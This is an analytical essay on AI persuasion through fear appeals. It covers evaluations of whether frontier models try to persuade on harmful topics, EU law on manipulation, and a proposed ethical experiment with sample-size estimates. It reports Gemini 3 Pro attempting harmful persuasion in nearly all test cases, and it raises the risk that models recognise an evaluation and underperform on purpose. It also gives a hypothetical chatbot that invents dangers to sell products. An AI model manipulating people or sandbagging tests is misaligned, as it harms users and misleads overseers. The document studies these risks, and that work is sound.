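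The test found that models that almost always refused to help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) reports that by February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted to persuade in under 10 percent of the clearly harmful cases. Gemini 3 Pro did so in almost all of them, up from 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell from about 90 to about 25 percent when the researchers changed its reasoning setting from low to high, so an evaluation at one setting may not predict results at another.

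This test measures whether a model is willing to attempt persuasion, but not how persuasive it is, so a model that agrees to every request might still persuade nobody. The test also doesn't isolate fear or tailoring. A model that refuses to recruit terrorists could still exaggerate the risk of burglary to sell an alarm.

Kowal and colleagues also criticized Google DeepMind's study of persuasive effect for having too few participants. On one measure, the estimated odds of a change in belief more than doubled between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but the study was too small to show whether the difference was real. They thought the newer model was most likely more persuasive. The doubling could still be due to chance, but they are right about the sample size. Even if each model had talked to 421 people, the study could have reliably detected only a difference of about *d* = 0.19 or more,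 which is larger than the gain from tailoring in the better of the two charity experiments (0.12).

### What European law counts as harm

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative uses of AI, including subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the ban applies only when these practices "cause or are likely to cause... significant harm." The Act covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Anxiety is not listed, although a severe anxiety disorder might count as a disability.

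The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to meet some of their duties under the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A regulator therefore needs evidence of what people did and how it harmed them. A count of frightening messages or a small average change in attitudes would not be enough.

These rules are harder to apply when each person loses only a little. If a chatbot used false warnings to sell a million people a useless $5 app, they would lose $5 million in total but only $5 each. Akbulut and colleagues count smaller harms in their experiments partly because such harms can add up across a society.

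### An experiment that separates fear from tailoring

A better test would vary fear and tailoring independently and measure an action that takes time and effort. For example, participants could first rate how much they worry about a dozen everyday dangers, such as phone fraud, house fires and food poisoning. A week later, each would read a message about one danger that recommends a free safety checklist, which takes ten unpaid minutes to complete.

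The experiment would vary the message in three ways.

| What varies | Versions | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of danger | The reader's main worry, another person's main worry, or the best message for everyone | The gain from correct tailoring and the loss from false tailoring |
| Depicted fear | Low, moderate or high | Whether the effect of fear reaches a plateau, and whether tailoring gets past it |
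| Response efficacy | Strong or weak evidence that the checklist helps | Whether fear backfires when the remedy is unconvincing |

Crossing these versions produces 18 groups. The false tailoring would reuse messages written for other participants. If Ruth, the bank customer, dreads phone fraud, she would receive a message about it, and the same message would go to someone who hardly thinks about phone fraud. Overall, both conditions would use the same messages, so any difference in compliance would come from the match, not the quality of the writing.

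The generic message has to be strong, so researchers should write many candidates, test them on a separate group of people and keep the best at each level of fear. All messages should be the same length and make the same number of checkable claims, because language models seem to persuade largely by supplying information. Half the messages could describe the most effective step on the checklist and half the least effective, to vary response efficacy without lying.

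In this design, comparing generic low-fear messages with generic moderate-fear ones would measure the effect of fear, and comparing a generic fear appeal with an AI-tailored one would measure the combined effect of tailoring and AI. Separating those two effects would require another group that receives tailored messages written by humans.

Tailoring to the worries people report would show what a persuader could gain with nearly perfect information. Participants in a further group could allow the model to read their earlier chats and guess their main worry. The researchers could then measure how often it guesses right (*q* in the formula for the average gain) and how much compliance it loses through wrong guesses.

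To get the best performance out of the model, the researchers should also try several sets of instructions before the experiment, for both the generic and the tailored messages. OpenAI treats a single attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what it can do. A model might also recognize the experiment and hold back. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks, and persuasion tests need a similar check.

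Single messages would not show how the model adapts to a person's replies, so a second experiment should use conversations. The model could receive the participant's own chat history, another participant's, or none. If another participant's history worked just as well as the participant's own, the personal details in the history would not be making the model more persuasive.

### How many people it needs

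Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent risk of seeing one that isn't there. For a comparison between two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² ≈ 15.7 / *d*²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent chance. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people.

To find out whether fear and tailoring strengthen each other, researchers have to estimate an interaction. In a two-by-two design, this is how much tailoring raises compliance with a frightening message, minus how much it raises compliance with a plain one. Random error from all four groups affects the estimate, so detecting an interaction takes twice as many people per group as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups.

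| Effect to detect | People per group, scaled outcome | People per group, yes-or-no outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.29 (average fear appeal) | 190 | 350 |
| 0.10 (assumed gain from a correct guess) | 1,570 | 3,100 |
| 0.05 (close to the average gain after wrong guesses) | 6,280 | 12,600 |
| Interaction of 0.10 | 3,140 | 6,100 |

The last column uses the same threshold assumption as the earlier conversions and a 20 percent compliance rate in the comparison groups. Yes-or-no outcomes need about twice as many people because they provide less information about each person. Counting how many of the checklist's steps each person completes would avoid much of this increase, unless most people complete none.

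The proposed experiment would test each combination of fear and tailoring in two groups, one given strong evidence for the checklist and the other weak evidence. Detecting an interaction of 0.10 requires 3,140 people per combination, or 1,570 in each of the 18 groups. The total would be 28,260 people, or about 55,000 with a yes-or-no outcome. Both totals are smaller than the 76,977 participants in the 2025 study of political conversations by Hackenburg and colleagues. Paying 28,260 people $4 each would cost about $113,000.

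Most existing studies of manipulation or personalization are too small to detect such effects. For some of these studies, the next table shows the smallest effect each had an 80 percent chance of detecting, assuming a scaled outcome.

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest detectable *d* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with and without personal data, in live debates | About 225 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and flashcards, if all 610 people were in this comparison | 421 and 189 | 0.25 |
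| Gemini with and without an instruction to manipulate, in one of the nine DeepMind studies | About 370 | 0.21 |
| Climate letter from the reader's own child and from a stranger | 480 and 515 | 0.18 |
| The nine DeepMind studies combined | About 3,400 | 0.07 |

Only the combined DeepMind data could reliably detect an effect of 0.10, and those studies varied an instruction to manipulate, not tailoring.

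The proposed experiment would also settle much of the argument about a plateau. In the older experiments, the interval for the difference between high and moderate fear ran from −0.34 to 0.24. With 9,420 people at each level of fear, the interval would extend only about 0.03 on either side of the estimate. For correctly tailored messages alone, it would extend about 0.05, which is narrow enough to show whether high fear persuades more than moderate fear when the danger is chosen for the individual.

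### What to record

Participants should rate their fear before the message, after the description of the danger, and after the advice. This would show whether tailoring frightens people more and whether the advice relieves that fear.

Defensive responses are easy to miss because the most defensive people may stop reading. The analysis should therefore include everyone assigned a message and count those who quit as not complying. Researchers could also record how long people spend on the frightening part, whether they dispute it, and whether they open a second message a week later. A fear appeal that gets people to act once but makes them ignore the next warning may still work for a fraudster, but it may be a failure for a fire service, which needs people to heed later warnings.

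Delayed outcomes matter because a message may only make people act sooner. Someone who was going to test a smoke alarm next week may do it today, and after a month the comparison group will have caught up. Follow-ups at one week and three months would show whether the gain lasts. They should also measure whether people are still worried and what they believe about other dangers, since a frightening message can strengthen false beliefs that it doesn't address.

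The researchers should report results by general anxiety and by worry about the specific danger, because the two have different implications for a persuader. Among the most anxious quarter of participants, the proposed experiment would estimate the difference between true tailoring and the generic message to within about 0.06 standard deviations.

The average can still hide a few extremely susceptible people. Detecting them with one message per person would take about 100,000 people per group, but sending each person several messages would take far fewer. Suppose 1,000 people each receive ten tailored messages over several months. Ten highly susceptible people have a 70 percent chance of complying with each message, and the other 990 have a 20 percent chance. If each decision is independent, six or seven of the ten will comply at least seven times, compared with about one of the 990. Each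 person would also need to receive generic messages, to distinguish people who are susceptible to tailoring from those who agree to everything.

### Frightening people ethically

Akbulut and colleagues studied outcomes less serious than the significant harm covered by European law, because inflicting real harm on participants would be indefensible. King says Google DeepMind is still exploring how to test manipulation ethically in higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held beliefs.

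The proposed experiment reduces the risk by using real but ordinary dangers, true statements and an action that benefits the participant. Its most frightening messages should be no more graphic than existing public safety campaigns. With these limits, the results may not show how people respond to a persuader who lies or wants their money. A later experiment could let participants spend part of a bonus on a product of doubtful value, then return the money at the end.

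Participants can give meaningful consent only if they know beforehand that some messages may worry them, that some will try to persuade them, and that they can leave without losing their pay. Researchers who want to use chat histories need separate permission, since people may have told a chatbot things they wouldn't tell a researcher. These warnings could make participants more guarded than ordinary users, but in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, the AI changed people's preferences even though they knew it would try to persuade them.

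Screening is a harder problem because the people a careful ethics board would want to exclude, such as those with severe anxiety or a recent trauma, may be the ones a tailored fear appeal affects most. Excluding them could hide the harm the experiment was designed to find. Researchers could check whether the effect grows steadily with anxiety among the people they do include, but they would be guessing about anyone more anxious than that. It would help to have a few hundred people read the milder messages first, and an independent board check for distress before anyone sees the stronger ones.

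Participants also need a debriefing, in which researchers explain the experiment and correct any false impression. In the DeepMind studies, people watched a video, read an explanation and had to complete a comprehension quiz. With a three-month follow-up, debriefing people immediately would weaken the effect researchers want to track, but waiting would leave them worried for longer than necessary. As a compromise, researchers could tell everyone on the first day how common the danger is and where to get help, and explain the tailoring only after the last follow-up.

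### Why simulated users cannot replace frightened people

Tests with simulated users are cheap and don't frighten real people. They are also the only option for some topics, such as terrorist recruitment, that researchers can't ethically test on real people. A simulated listener is a reasonable choice in the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation because it measures only whether the model tries to persuade.

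A simulated listener is much less suitable for measuring the effect of fear. A language model can write what a frightened retired woman might say, but it has no savings to lose and no daughter to phone. It normally reads the whole message and replies, while a real person may stop reading, or lie awake and change her mind the next morning. If the persuader and the listener are versions of the same model, they may also make the same mistakes about what frightens people.

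Simulated users may even distort measurements of a model's propensity to manipulate, since Gemini manipulated them more often than it did real people in the DeepMind experiments. Benchmarks such as DarkBench, which tests models' replies for manipulative design patterns, avoid this problem by leaving out extended conversation, but they can't show whether the replies would change anyone's mind.

The proposed experiment could test how well simulated users predict human responses. Before recruiting anyone, researchers could show all 18 types of message to simulated participants with the same range of ages, worries and anxiety as the planned human sample, then publish the predicted results. If the simulation correctly predicted who quits, where fear stops helping and which remedies fail, its predictions about messages too frightening to show people would be more credible. Correctly predicting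 that fear appeals work on average would prove little, because models learn from published research that already reports this result.

### Counting fear tactics

Akbulut and colleagues did not find the consistent link they had hoped for between the number of manipulative tactics in a model's replies and how much people changed. Such a link would let developers estimate harm from transcripts, without recruiting participants.

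A count of fear tactics would predict compliance poorly, because a single accurate remark about someone's main worry may work better than a dozen crude scares. A count also leaves out the recommended action. And if developers train models to score well, the models may learn to frighten people in ways the scoring system doesn't detect.

Counting manipulation attempts can still be worthwhile, because manipulation may be wrong even when it fails. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish outcome harm, which people suffer as a result of manipulation, from process harm, which is the attempt to bypass their ability to reason. Suppose a chatbot invents a wave of burglaries to sell Ruth an alarm, and she ignores it. She has lost nothing, but the chatbot tried to steer her instead of informing her, which most people would object to if a salesman did it.

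This argument applies to false or exaggerated dangers, not to fear in general. A chatbot that tells a smoker his true risk of lung cancer may frighten him without wronging him. Penalizing every mention of danger would discourage useful warnings, so the count should cover only invented dangers, inflated probabilities and remedies that don't work. Developers should publish it separately from the persuasive effect, because a low score on one does not make up for a high score on the other.
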